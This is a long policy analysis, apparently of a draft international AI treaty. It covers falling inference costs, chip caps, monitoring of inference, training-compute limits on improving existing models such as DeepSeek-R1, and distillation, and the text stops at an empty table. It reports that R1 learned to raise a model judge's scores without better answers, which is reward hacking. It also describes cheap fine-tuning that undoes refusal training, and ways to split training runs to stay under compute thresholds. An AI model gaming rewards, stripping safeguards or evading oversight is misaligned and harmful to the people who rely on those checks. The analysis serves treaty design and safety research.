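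Prices have fallen even faster than hardware requirements. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Its most striking example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model at the end of January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

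The rate is 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It also slows with time. Just after the first model reaches a score, the cost of matching that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. They also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

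The 13-fold figure tracks the price of reaching a given score with any model, and the GPQA example compares two different models. The cost of running the same weights, which matters more for a treaty on existing models, falls more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in the price of a given score to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Hardware can't be the main cause, since Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computing. Better chips and competition between hosts also make old weights cheaper to run. Better algorithms do so when they improve the software that serves a model, but not when they improve the training of its successor.

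An input limit would therefore slow but not stop the fall in the price of running a model. A limit on training would hold back successor models, and a limit on chips would hold back better hardware, but hosts would still compete and engineers would still write better software for running existing models.

### Whether a cap on chips is enough

The best reply to the argument that input limits leave existing capability in circulation is that weights can't run without chips, even if most of the argument's premises are true. The supply of chips determines how many copies can run at once and how fast. It also affects how well each copy works, because reasoning models give better answers when they can use more computation. On this view, a chip limit restricts the use of every model, old or new, without anyone having to find copies of the weights.

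The strength of this reply depends on how many copies of the model a harm requires, and it fails for harms that need only one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that each of GLM-5.3's attacks in the Firefox test described earlier cost about $1,000, and that the browser has more than 200 million users. At around $2.50 an hour per chip, $1,000 would rent sixteen H100s for about a day. Someone seeking dangerous advice in biology needs even less computing power, since one copy can write several thousand tokens in a few minutes. A chip limit low enough to prevent that would have to cover individual machines.

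The reply is much stronger for harms that need millions of copies, such as a government replacing a large part of a workforce at once, or having a model read and act on the private messages of an entire population. On the estimate above, a million copies of K2.5 would need about 160,000 H100s, which would cost about $5 billion at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cap on chips would therefore be a real obstacle, and hiding enough chips to break it would be very hard.

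Smaller models weaken the cap even for these harms, because more copies fit on each chip. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. The cap's effectiveness would then depend on whether a cheap model was capable enough to cause the harm in question.

The draft agreement does little to limit total inference. It sets no ceiling on inference at declared sites, though it allows the United States and China to agree on limits to annual world chip production. Scher and colleagues intend these limits to leave room for replacing worn-out chips, so a company or government could lawfully run millions of copies of an old model for as long as the agreement lasted, provided it did so in a monitored building.

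Freezing the world's stock of chips would also freeze each country's share of the model copies that can run on them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese negotiator would presumably see a cap on new chips as a rule that lets America run about seven times as many AI workers as China indefinitely.

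AI research falls somewhere between these cases. If an existing model were good enough at research, a hundred copies running continuously could do the work of a respectable laboratory, and they could fit on an undeclared cluster. But they would need chips for their experiments as well as for running the model, and sixteen H100s split between the two would support little of either. The reply therefore holds to the extent that progress in AI depends on large experiments, which is disputed. If better algorithms come mainly from ideas that a few chips can test, a cap would do little to slow their discovery.

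### Monitoring inference

A treaty meant to prevent one-copy harms has to control what people run, as well as how many chips they own. The draft provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic at declared sites. If these measures can't show that the chips aren't being used for prohibited work, the operator has to switch the chips off. But the measures are mainly meant to detect large-scale training, which Scher and colleagues say is much easier than checking that nobody is using an existing model for something dangerous.

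Training is easier to detect than running a model, partly because it causes more network traffic. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange corrections to the weights, which for a large model can mean hundreds of gigabytes at a time. A cluster that only runs a model receives and sends mostly text, at a few bytes per token. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips, but only a slow connection to anything outside it. Each group could then serve a model to users, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment, but wouldn't have to read anyone's code.

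Limits on bandwidth cannot separate harmless answers from harmful ones, because both are sent out as text. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) names two further measures: verifying that chips run only approved models, or looking for prohibited work such as weapons development or AI research.

An approved-model list would work roughly as follows. A technical body tests a model and, if it judges the model safe, records the hash of its weights. Operators of declared sites state which listed model they are running and keep records of its inputs and outputs. Inspectors then pick a random sample of these records, run the same inputs through the approved weights on their own equipment, and compare the results. If the operator has been running a different model, the outputs should not match. Since even slight fine-tuning changes both the hash and the outputs, every modified version would need its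 own test and entry. This would make the list slow to maintain, but inspectors would not have to judge what each user was trying to do.

This works only if both sides trust the computers on which the inspectors repeat the work. The records may contain trade secrets or military plans, and Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Some chips have protected areas that can prove which program and weights they are running without revealing the data. These would help, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

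To look for prohibited work, inspectors or software acting for them must examine what people ask a model and what it answers. Many AI companies already screen conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete this screening is or whether it would remain reliable for more capable models. Examining conversations is also far more intrusive than counting chips. A hospital or a foreign ministry might accept a camera pointed at its servers but refuse to let a foreign inspector read its questions. AI research is especially hard to screen for because a request to speed up a piece of code may or may not be part of it.

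The hardware for this is also immature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty mechanisms, from billing records to chips that enforce limits themselves, and finds that those most needed for verifying a treaty are the least developed. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but with operators who cooperated. Meters built into chips would need another 18 months to four years of development, by an estimate Ansari cites, and then four more years to become widespread enough. For some years, then, monitoring would depend mainly on people, cameras and access to buildings.

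Both the list and the screening apply only where inspectors know a model is running. Scher and Thiergart explain that monitoring inference is difficult because a treaty has to cover all of it. They suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and watching it closely. This could work for a model that its developer has kept private, but not for K2.5, whose weights are already on other people's disks.

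For public weights, the remaining option is to lower the limit on the size of cluster that people may own without monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. If the memory limit is reduced in proportion, the same arithmetic gives these results.

| Largest unmonitored machine | Memory | What would still run on it at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
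| 16 H100s, as in the draft | 1,280 GB | Kimi K2.5, with nearly a hundred long tasks at once |
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | Kimi K2.5, with about six long tasks |
| 1 H100 | 80 GB | gpt-oss-120b |
| 1 RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | Models with around 30 billion weights |

Halving the limit would cut the number of K2.5 copies on a single cluster by more than 90%, but it would not stop anyone from running the model. A limit low enough to exclude gpt-oss-120b would require monitoring individual chips. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 100,000 H100s easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find, which is partly why they set the limit no lower than sixteen. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections they take as a model, monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities,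 whereas, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026.

### Barnett's argument for stopping earlier

Peter Barnett, one of the draft agreement's authors, concludes from difficulties like these that governments should never let things get to the point where they need to control inference. Much of his argument depends on a broad definition. Barnett calls an AI system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four conditions:

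1. It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
2. It can substantially help to develop a system that can.
3. Someone could modify it so that it could cause such harm directly.
4. Someone could modify it so that it could help to develop such a system.

Barnett argues that a treaty can restrict training and leave inference alone as long as no model meets any of these conditions. People then keep the benefits of the AI they have, so they give up less under the treaty and are more likely to support it. Once somebody trains a model that meets one of the conditions, governments would at least have to monitor the developer's inference and watch for signs that the weights were leaking. Barnett thinks they couldn't simply order the model's destruction, because nobody can yet prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

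A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. To contain the model, governments would have to monitor every cluster capable of running it and check what each one was doing. If the weights became public and the model could run on an unmonitored cluster, preventing its use could be "effectively impossible". Barnett concludes that it would be far easier not to train such a model at all.

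Rules on inference are harder to enforce than limits on training. Someone who breaks a training limit has to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks or months before getting anything of value, and inspectors who discover the run halfway through can still stop it. With inference, a violator may have what they want within minutes. Inspectors also have only a few buildings to check for large training runs, but to enforce an inference rule they would have to check every place that could hold a copy of the dangerous model.

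The claim that a dangerous model would fit on a small cluster is less certain than it was. Barnett considers it very likely and cites weights of around one terabyte for the top open models, which is below the draft's memory limit, but K3 already exceeds that limit. If the first catastrophically dangerous model were several times larger than K3, governments could cover most of the machines able to run it by monitoring the larger clusters, and a training limit would delay smaller models with the same abilities. That would give governments some time, though quantisation and software improvements would gradually shorten it. A drafter who wanted to preserve this advantage would have reason to base the memory limit on what inference requires, instead of reusing the number Scher and colleagues chose to prevent distributed training.

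Barnett's standard of success is also demanding. He wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous model from being used anywhere, because he thinks one failure could lead to human extinction. A government more worried about cybercrime might settle for requiring commercial hosts to run only approved models, and accept that a few thousand people would run other models on their own machines. That would be worthwhile if most offenders lacked the money or skill to do so, but it would do little to stop a single group from using an old model to build a much stronger one.

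The second and fourth conditions are the hardest to apply, because "substantially" has no numerical threshold. Barnett treats the systems of mid-2026 as not catastrophically dangerous, and would let people continue using them. But companies already use models heavily to develop their successors. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. This measures spending and is little evidence of how much the agents speed up research, but it raises the question of whether existing models meet the second condition. If a treaty is to permit inference on the grounds that today's models are safe, somebody has to decide how much help with research is too much and test each model against that condition before the treaty starts.

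## Working out how far an existing model can be improved under a training limit

Barnett's conditions cover both what a model can already do and what someone could turn it into. A drafter therefore has to estimate how much an owner could improve an existing model within the training limit.

An owner can change the weights by fine-tuning the model on examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. An owner can also get better results without changing the weights by writing better prompts, providing tools such as a search engine or a program that runs the model's code, letting the model reason for longer about a problem, or having it attempt the problem many times.

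| Method | Changes the weights? | Treatment under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Free below 10^22 FLOP, needs approval up to 10^23, banned above |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | The same, but the draft doesn't say whether the model's practice answers count |
| Better prompts and tools | No | No FLOP limit, but research into new techniques may be restricted |
| Longer reasoning, repeated attempts | No | No FLOP limit |

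Scher and colleagues count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, but not prompting. They are less clear about research. The articles of their draft agreement restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose models, while the commentary extends the restriction to inference algorithms. If the commentary governs, an engineer could keep using today's prompting techniques but might break the agreement by looking for better ones.

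### How much training fits on an undeclared cluster

The time a cluster needs for a given amount of training is:

days = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data and for each other. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. The draft counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

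| Assumption for 16 H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50% utilisation (the drafters' figure) | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 8-bit, 23% utilisation | 16 days | 159 days | 4.4 years |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 18 days | 183 days | 5 years |

The drafters' assumption equals the full 16-bit peak speed, which no real 16-bit training run reaches. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates the 23% for DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit training run on 2,048 chips. A small cluster might do better, since it has fewer chips to coordinate, but reinforcement learning often does worse. The drafters' times are therefore close to the minimum, which is a sensible basis for planning against an evader.

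Memory may limit the evader more than computing speed does. Ordinary training keeps several numbers for each weight, including the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones, and commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight. The 1,280 GB on an undeclared cluster would be enough to train a model with 80 billion weights, although it can run one with a trillion. Engineers often get around this limit by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, or by moving some of these numbers to ordinary computer memory, which is slower. These workarounds suit modest fine-tuning better than a long reinforcement learning run on a very large model.

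### DeepSeek-R1 as a test of the limit

The best-documented case of improving an existing model is DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek started with the base version of its existing model V3, which was trained only to predict text, and used reinforcement learning to turn it into a model that reasons at length before answering. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the additional cost of R1 was only $294,000, a figure DeepSeek first disclosed in the supplement to its 2025 paper in Nature. The roughly $6 million that commentators quoted as the cost of R1 was mostly the cost of V3.

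The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the method. At each training step, the model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and wrote 16 answers to each. A program gave each answer a reward, *r*, mainly for being correct. The software then compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question:

advantage = (*r* − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

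Training adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Nobody showed the model how to solve the problems. Over 10,400 steps, the experimental version, R1-Zero, raised its score from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 from it in several stages, alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table compares R1 with the ordinary V3 assistant, which had already been through some post-training.

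| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese mathematics olympiad | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0% | 63.7% |

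DeepSeek acknowledges that the training data may include reworded versions of some older test questions. This is unlikely to explain the gain on CNMO 2024, because that exam took place after the company had finished collecting V3's data.

Whether the draft would have allowed this depends on how an inspector measures it. R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. R1 took another 41,000 hours, and creating its fine-tuning examples took 5,000. If the chips ran 16-bit calculations at 40% utilisation, the total of 147,000 hours comes to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the post-training limit. The total would exceed the limit at any utilisation above 19%.

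Counting the answers gives a much lower figure. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. Epoch AI calculates that each token took about eight FLOP per active weight, roughly half to generate the answer and half to train on it. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, R1-Zero took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Estimate | FLOP | Share of the 10^23 limit |
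|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI in January 2025, R1-Zero | 6.1 × 10^23 | 610% |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation, R1-Zero and R1 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 210% |
| Chip-hours at 40% utilisation, R1-Zero only | 1.4 × 10^23 | 140% |
| Count of answers, R1-Zero only | 1.3 × 10^22 | 13% |

Epoch AI's estimate is so high because DeepSeek had not yet published the number of answers per step, and Epoch AI assumed 65,536 from the company's earlier work. The estimate based on counting answers is probably the best of the four, though it uses a guess for their average length. It implies that the chips ran at less than 4% of their 16-bit peak. That is very low, but the memory bottleneck that slows inference also slows generating practice answers, and many chips may sit idle until the longest answer in a batch is finished.

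So R1-Zero probably stayed well under the limit and would have needed only the inspectors' approval. An inspector with the training code could do the same count. But an intelligence agency that knew only how many chips a site had and how long they ran could easily conclude that the operator had broken the agreement.

A project from October 2026 also appears to fit. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records about 53,000 hours on Nvidia H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, for a model aimed at Indian languages. Most of those hours went to further training on ordinary text, including a phase of 974 billion tokens, and only 763 went to reinforcement learning. At 40% utilisation, the recorded hours come to 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP. This total leaves out failed runs and experiments, and the draft doesn't specify whether those should count towards a model's limit.

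The limit rules out some recent upgrades. Moonshot's upgrade from K2 to K2.5 took nearly 30 times as much training as the limit allows. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training.

### Practice answers and repeated runs

Writing practice answers is inference, but in reinforcement learning the model can't improve without them, so writing them seems to be part of the "computational process that optimizes" the weights in the draft's definition. Researchers already count computation this way. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) studies how best to divide a roughly fixed amount of computation, including the computation used to evaluate answers.

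A developer could get around this by separating the two activities. The model would first write a large number of answers, a program would discard the wrong ones, and the developer would later fine-tune the model on the rest. DeepSeek did this in one stage of R1, collecting about 800,000 examples that averaged 5,355 tokens. Two or three passes through them cost V3 between 1.9 and 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so under the draft the fine-tuning would need no permission at all. (DeepSeek used the same examples to train smaller models, which is distillation.)

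Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the recitals of the European Union's AI Act count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, along with pre-training, towards a model's total training compute. A treaty could borrow that wording, but inspectors would struggle to apply it because a cluster generating synthetic data looks much like one serving customers, and the developer can say that the data came from somebody else.

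The draft also sets its limits per run and has no clear rule for adding runs together. R1's 41,000 hours come to about 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and the chip-hour estimate exceeds the limit only if R1-Zero is added. An inspector might well treat the two as a single project because DeepSeek used R1-Zero's outputs in preparing R1, although it started R1 afresh from the V3 base.

The gap is wider for small runs. An owner with sixteen H100s could train a model up to just below 10^22 FLOP, save it, and begin a new run from the saved file a week later. On the drafters' assumptions, the cluster could complete fifty such runs a year, for a total of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is five times the post-training limit, and no single run would require a report. Even at the slowest speed in the table of training times, the total would be twice the limit. Inspectors could argue that fifty linked runs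 are one "process", but a drafter should settle the question in the text, which would take only one sentence.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the computation that trained the original model, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Counting the aggregate would close the gap for declared projects. It would be harder to enforce for open-weight models, because someone who downloads a modified model may not know how much training others have already done on it.

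Their 15% is a poor measure of danger, though. They derive it from research on pre-training, where about 14% more computation reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest change they consider statistically reliable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of V3's pre-training computation, and this multiplied its AIME score by five. For V3, a 15% allowance would be 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the draft's limit.

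### What limits the gains

Not every old model can be expected to improve as much as V3's base did when it was trained into R1. V3's base was an unusually good starting point, because it was strong for its time and had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Strength matters because a model has to answer a question correctly occasionally before training can reinforce its success. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward, so the formula gives each one an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

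Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how much the starting point matters. They trained small models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on worked examples, and gave them reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They could test 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning with chess, which would cost far too much with large language models. How well a model had learned to predict human moves was a good guide to its score after reinforcement learning, and models with longer pre-training also improved faster. A one-billion-weight language model trained on mathematics followed the same pattern.

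A fixed training limit favours owners of the strongest pre-treaty models, though larger models get less practice from the same compute, which offsets some of the advantage. At eight FLOP per active weight per token, 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 340 billion tokens of practice with V3, but only 120 billion with Kimi K3.

Shen and colleagues also found that, over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about the same number of points. This matters greatly for recent models, which have already had a lot of reinforcement learning. If a developer used 10^24 FLOP on it before the treaty, another 10^23 would increase the total by a tenth, and the expected gain would be about 4% of that from a tenfold increase. The chess result may not carry over exactly to large models, but if it roughly does, the limit would hold back general improvement in models like K3 quite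 well. It would do much less to stop an owner from training the same model in a new, narrow skill, for which the model has had almost no reinforcement learning.

A program also has to be able to mark the skill. R1 improved much less on real software faults than on programming puzzles because, according to DeepSeek, testing each attempted repair took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used another model as the judge, and R1 learned to get higher scores without giving better answers. In one experiment, the judge's scores kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 steps. Later developers have extended the method to longer tasks, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, but someone still has to build a reliable test for each task.

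R1's results on the two SimpleQA tests suggest that reinforcement learning adds few facts. A model whose training text never described a chemical process is unlikely to learn it from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The owner can, however, add facts by training the model on new text. At six FLOP per active weight per token, 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train V3 on 450 billion tokens. That is probably more than most specialist fields have ever published, so the owner's main difficulty would be obtaining the text.

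### Getting more from the same weights

A training limit does not restrict improvements that leave the weights unchanged, and these can be large. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques including prompting, tools and ways of choosing among several answers, along with some fine-tuning. They expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. On the relevant benchmarks, most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold.

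Those results come from models that did little reasoning. Reasoning models already achieve much of the possible improvement, because reinforcement learning trains them to write long chains of thought and check their work. Extra computation still helps them, without any change to the weights. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) made a 32-billion-weight model continue reasoning whenever it would have stopped too early, and its AIME score rose from 50% to 57%.

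Pistillo and Villalobos cite a broader estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation on each answer lets a model match one trained with about 100 times as much computation. Beyond that, performance usually levels off, except in mathematics and programming. The estimate dates from 2023, so it shouldn't be added to the gains modern reasoning models already get from thinking for longer. But if even part of it still holds, a model trained at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with far more computation.

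They doubt that many companies would do this, because it makes every answer so expensive. The expense matters less to someone who needs only one good answer. The undeclared cluster from the earlier calculation can run nearly a hundred copies of Kimi K2.5, each generating up to 40 tokens a second. If an attempt at a hard problem takes 20,000 tokens, the cluster could make almost a hundred attempts in less than ten minutes, or in about a quarter of an hour with less efficient software.

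The owner then has to recognise the right answer. This is easy if the answer is a number that most attempts agree on, or a program that passes its tests, but much harder if it is a business strategy or an untested laboratory method. Repeated attempts and reinforcement learning are thus useful for many of the same tasks, and each can to some extent replace the other. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt but barely changed the share solved within 16 attempts. Shen and colleagues cite similar findings for language models, although in hard chess puzzles they also saw reinforcement learning bring out correct moves that the model had almost never tried before. An owner who can check a model's answers but is not allowed to train it further may therefore get part of the benefit of reinforcement learning by running the model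 more times on each problem.

### Safeguards in published weights

Post-training can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. For example, fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse certain requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues (2023) did this with a single chip for less than $200. The modified model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests and kept its general abilities. No FLOP limit that permits ordinary research could prevent fine-tuning on this scale.

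DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate on its own and much better when a separate risk control system screens the conversation. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without that system.

Refusal training is fragile because the model still has the knowledge it has learned not to share. Developers can instead remove the relevant documents before pre-training, so the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. They tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pre-training, and performed normally on unrelated subjects.

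This is a real improvement, but the test was small. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of what the draft lets anyone use without reporting it. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool might supply some of what the filter had removed.

Filters also miss some documents, a weakness that Shilov and colleagues (2025) tried to address in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small models to store knowledge of a chosen subject in a separate group of weights, then deleted that group. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did when a standard method had been used to make a finished model forget it. Whether this works in models the size of K3 is unknown.

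Both approaches have to start before or during pre-training, so a treaty can't apply them to models that already exist. For those, a drafter can at least find out how dangerous a modified version would be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, then compared it with its closed model o3. The modified model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk, and this contributed to the decision to publish the weights. The result applies only to the methods and tools of August 2025, and anyone who has the weights can try again with better ones.

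## Distillation: moving capability into a cheaper model

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, all built by Alibaba or Meta, on the 800,000 examples it had also used to train R1, and published them with R1 in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion weights and takes up about 335 GB at four bits per weight. The 32-billion-weight model distilled from it takes up 16 GB at the same precision, fits on a gaming graphics card, and does nearly as well in competition mathematics. A limit on the size of unmonitored machines can therefore stop them from running a large model while still letting them run a small one with many of the same skills, though how many depends on the distillation method, the smaller model and the subject.

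### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The idea of training a compact model to mimic a larger one dates from 2006, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). The standard version comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They began with models that sort inputs into classes, such as handwritten digits. For each class *i*, the model computes a score *z_i*, then turns the scores into probabilities:

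*q_i* = exp(*z_i* / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(*z_j* / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose a teacher model is given an image of a handwritten 2 and assigns the classes "2", "3" and "7" scores of 10, 5 and 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.01%, which is hardly more informative than the label "2". At T = 5 they are 65%, 24% and 11%. The student can now learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

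The developer runs the teacher on a set of examples at a high temperature and records the probabilities. The student then processes the same examples at the same temperature, and the training software adjusts its weights to reduce a combined error, which *Knowledge Distillation for Singing Voice Detection* (2020) writes in essentially this form:

loss = (1 − λ) × L_hard + λ × T² × L_soft

L_hard measures the student's error against the correct labels at T = 1. L_soft measures the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's at the higher temperature, and λ sets how much each counts. Raising the temperature shrinks the corrections from L_soft roughly in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving L_hard much less weight than L_soft. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

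In "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015), a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from the labels alone, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. In speech recognition, a single model trained on the averaged predictions of ten models kept more than 80% of the improvement in accuracy that the ten had achieved together.

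They also removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number, its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when it saw other digits. This makes it harder to control what a student learns by inspecting its training examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in language models. A student picked up a teacher's preference for owls from sequences of numbers that the teacher had written. This worked only if teacher and student came from the same base model, and such a preference is much simpler than a skill.

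A language model's classes are the tokens it could write next, often more than 100,000 of them, and it computes a new probability for each one every time it writes a token. To match all these probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's weights or a service that returns the full list. Commercial services return text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. In practice, only companies that own the teacher, or anyone using a teacher with public weights, can use this method.

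### Copying text and grading attempts

Most distillation of other companies' models uses only the text the teacher model generates. The developer sends the teacher questions, discards bad answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as with any other text. This requires only query access to the teacher.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers, replacing the marking program in reinforcement learning. The student then receives feedback on its own mistakes, though a single score shows little about where an answer went wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way, by having it grade answers against a rubric. DeepSeek's experience with model judges, described earlier, shows the risk that a student learns to earn higher scores from the judge without improving.

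A more informative version combines grading with probability matching. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token.

| Method | What the student learns from | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probabilities for every possible token | Weights, or a service that returns full probabilities |
| Copying text | The teacher's answers | Permission to ask questions |
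| Grading with scores | One score for each of the student's attempts | Permission to ask questions |
| Grading token by token | The teacher's probabilities for the student's own text | Weights, or a service that returns probabilities for supplied text |

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares token-by-token grading with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-weight model that had already learned from a larger teacher's text and scored 55% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning with automatic marking raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of chip time. Token-by-token grading raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Alibaba did not name the chips, but if they were H100s at 40% utilisation, the reinforcement learning took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP and the grading a tenth of that. Under the draft agreement, the reinforcement learning would have needed the inspectors'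 approval, but the grading would not.

### What students have learned, and for how much computation

Stanford's Alpaca showed in March 2023 that training a model on another model's text could be cheap. The researchers took 175 sample tasks written by hand for an earlier project and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 similar instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

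The s1 project by Muennighoff and colleagues in early 2025 used far fewer examples to teach a harder skill. They collected about 59,000 questions, selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Alibaba model on a Google reasoning model's answers to them. The student then solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8, before the researchers made it think for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples took more than fifty times as many chip hours and added one more correct answer.

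The s1 run lasted 26 minutes on 16 H100s, exactly the computing capacity that the draft lets anyone own without monitoring. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would be:

16 × 26 × 60 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 400 times below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires a report.

DeepSeek's experiment is the most useful for a treaty drafter because it includes a comparison. The company trained one copy of a 32-billion-weight Alibaba base model on R1's examples and trained another with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher.

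| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond, science | LiveCodeBench, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
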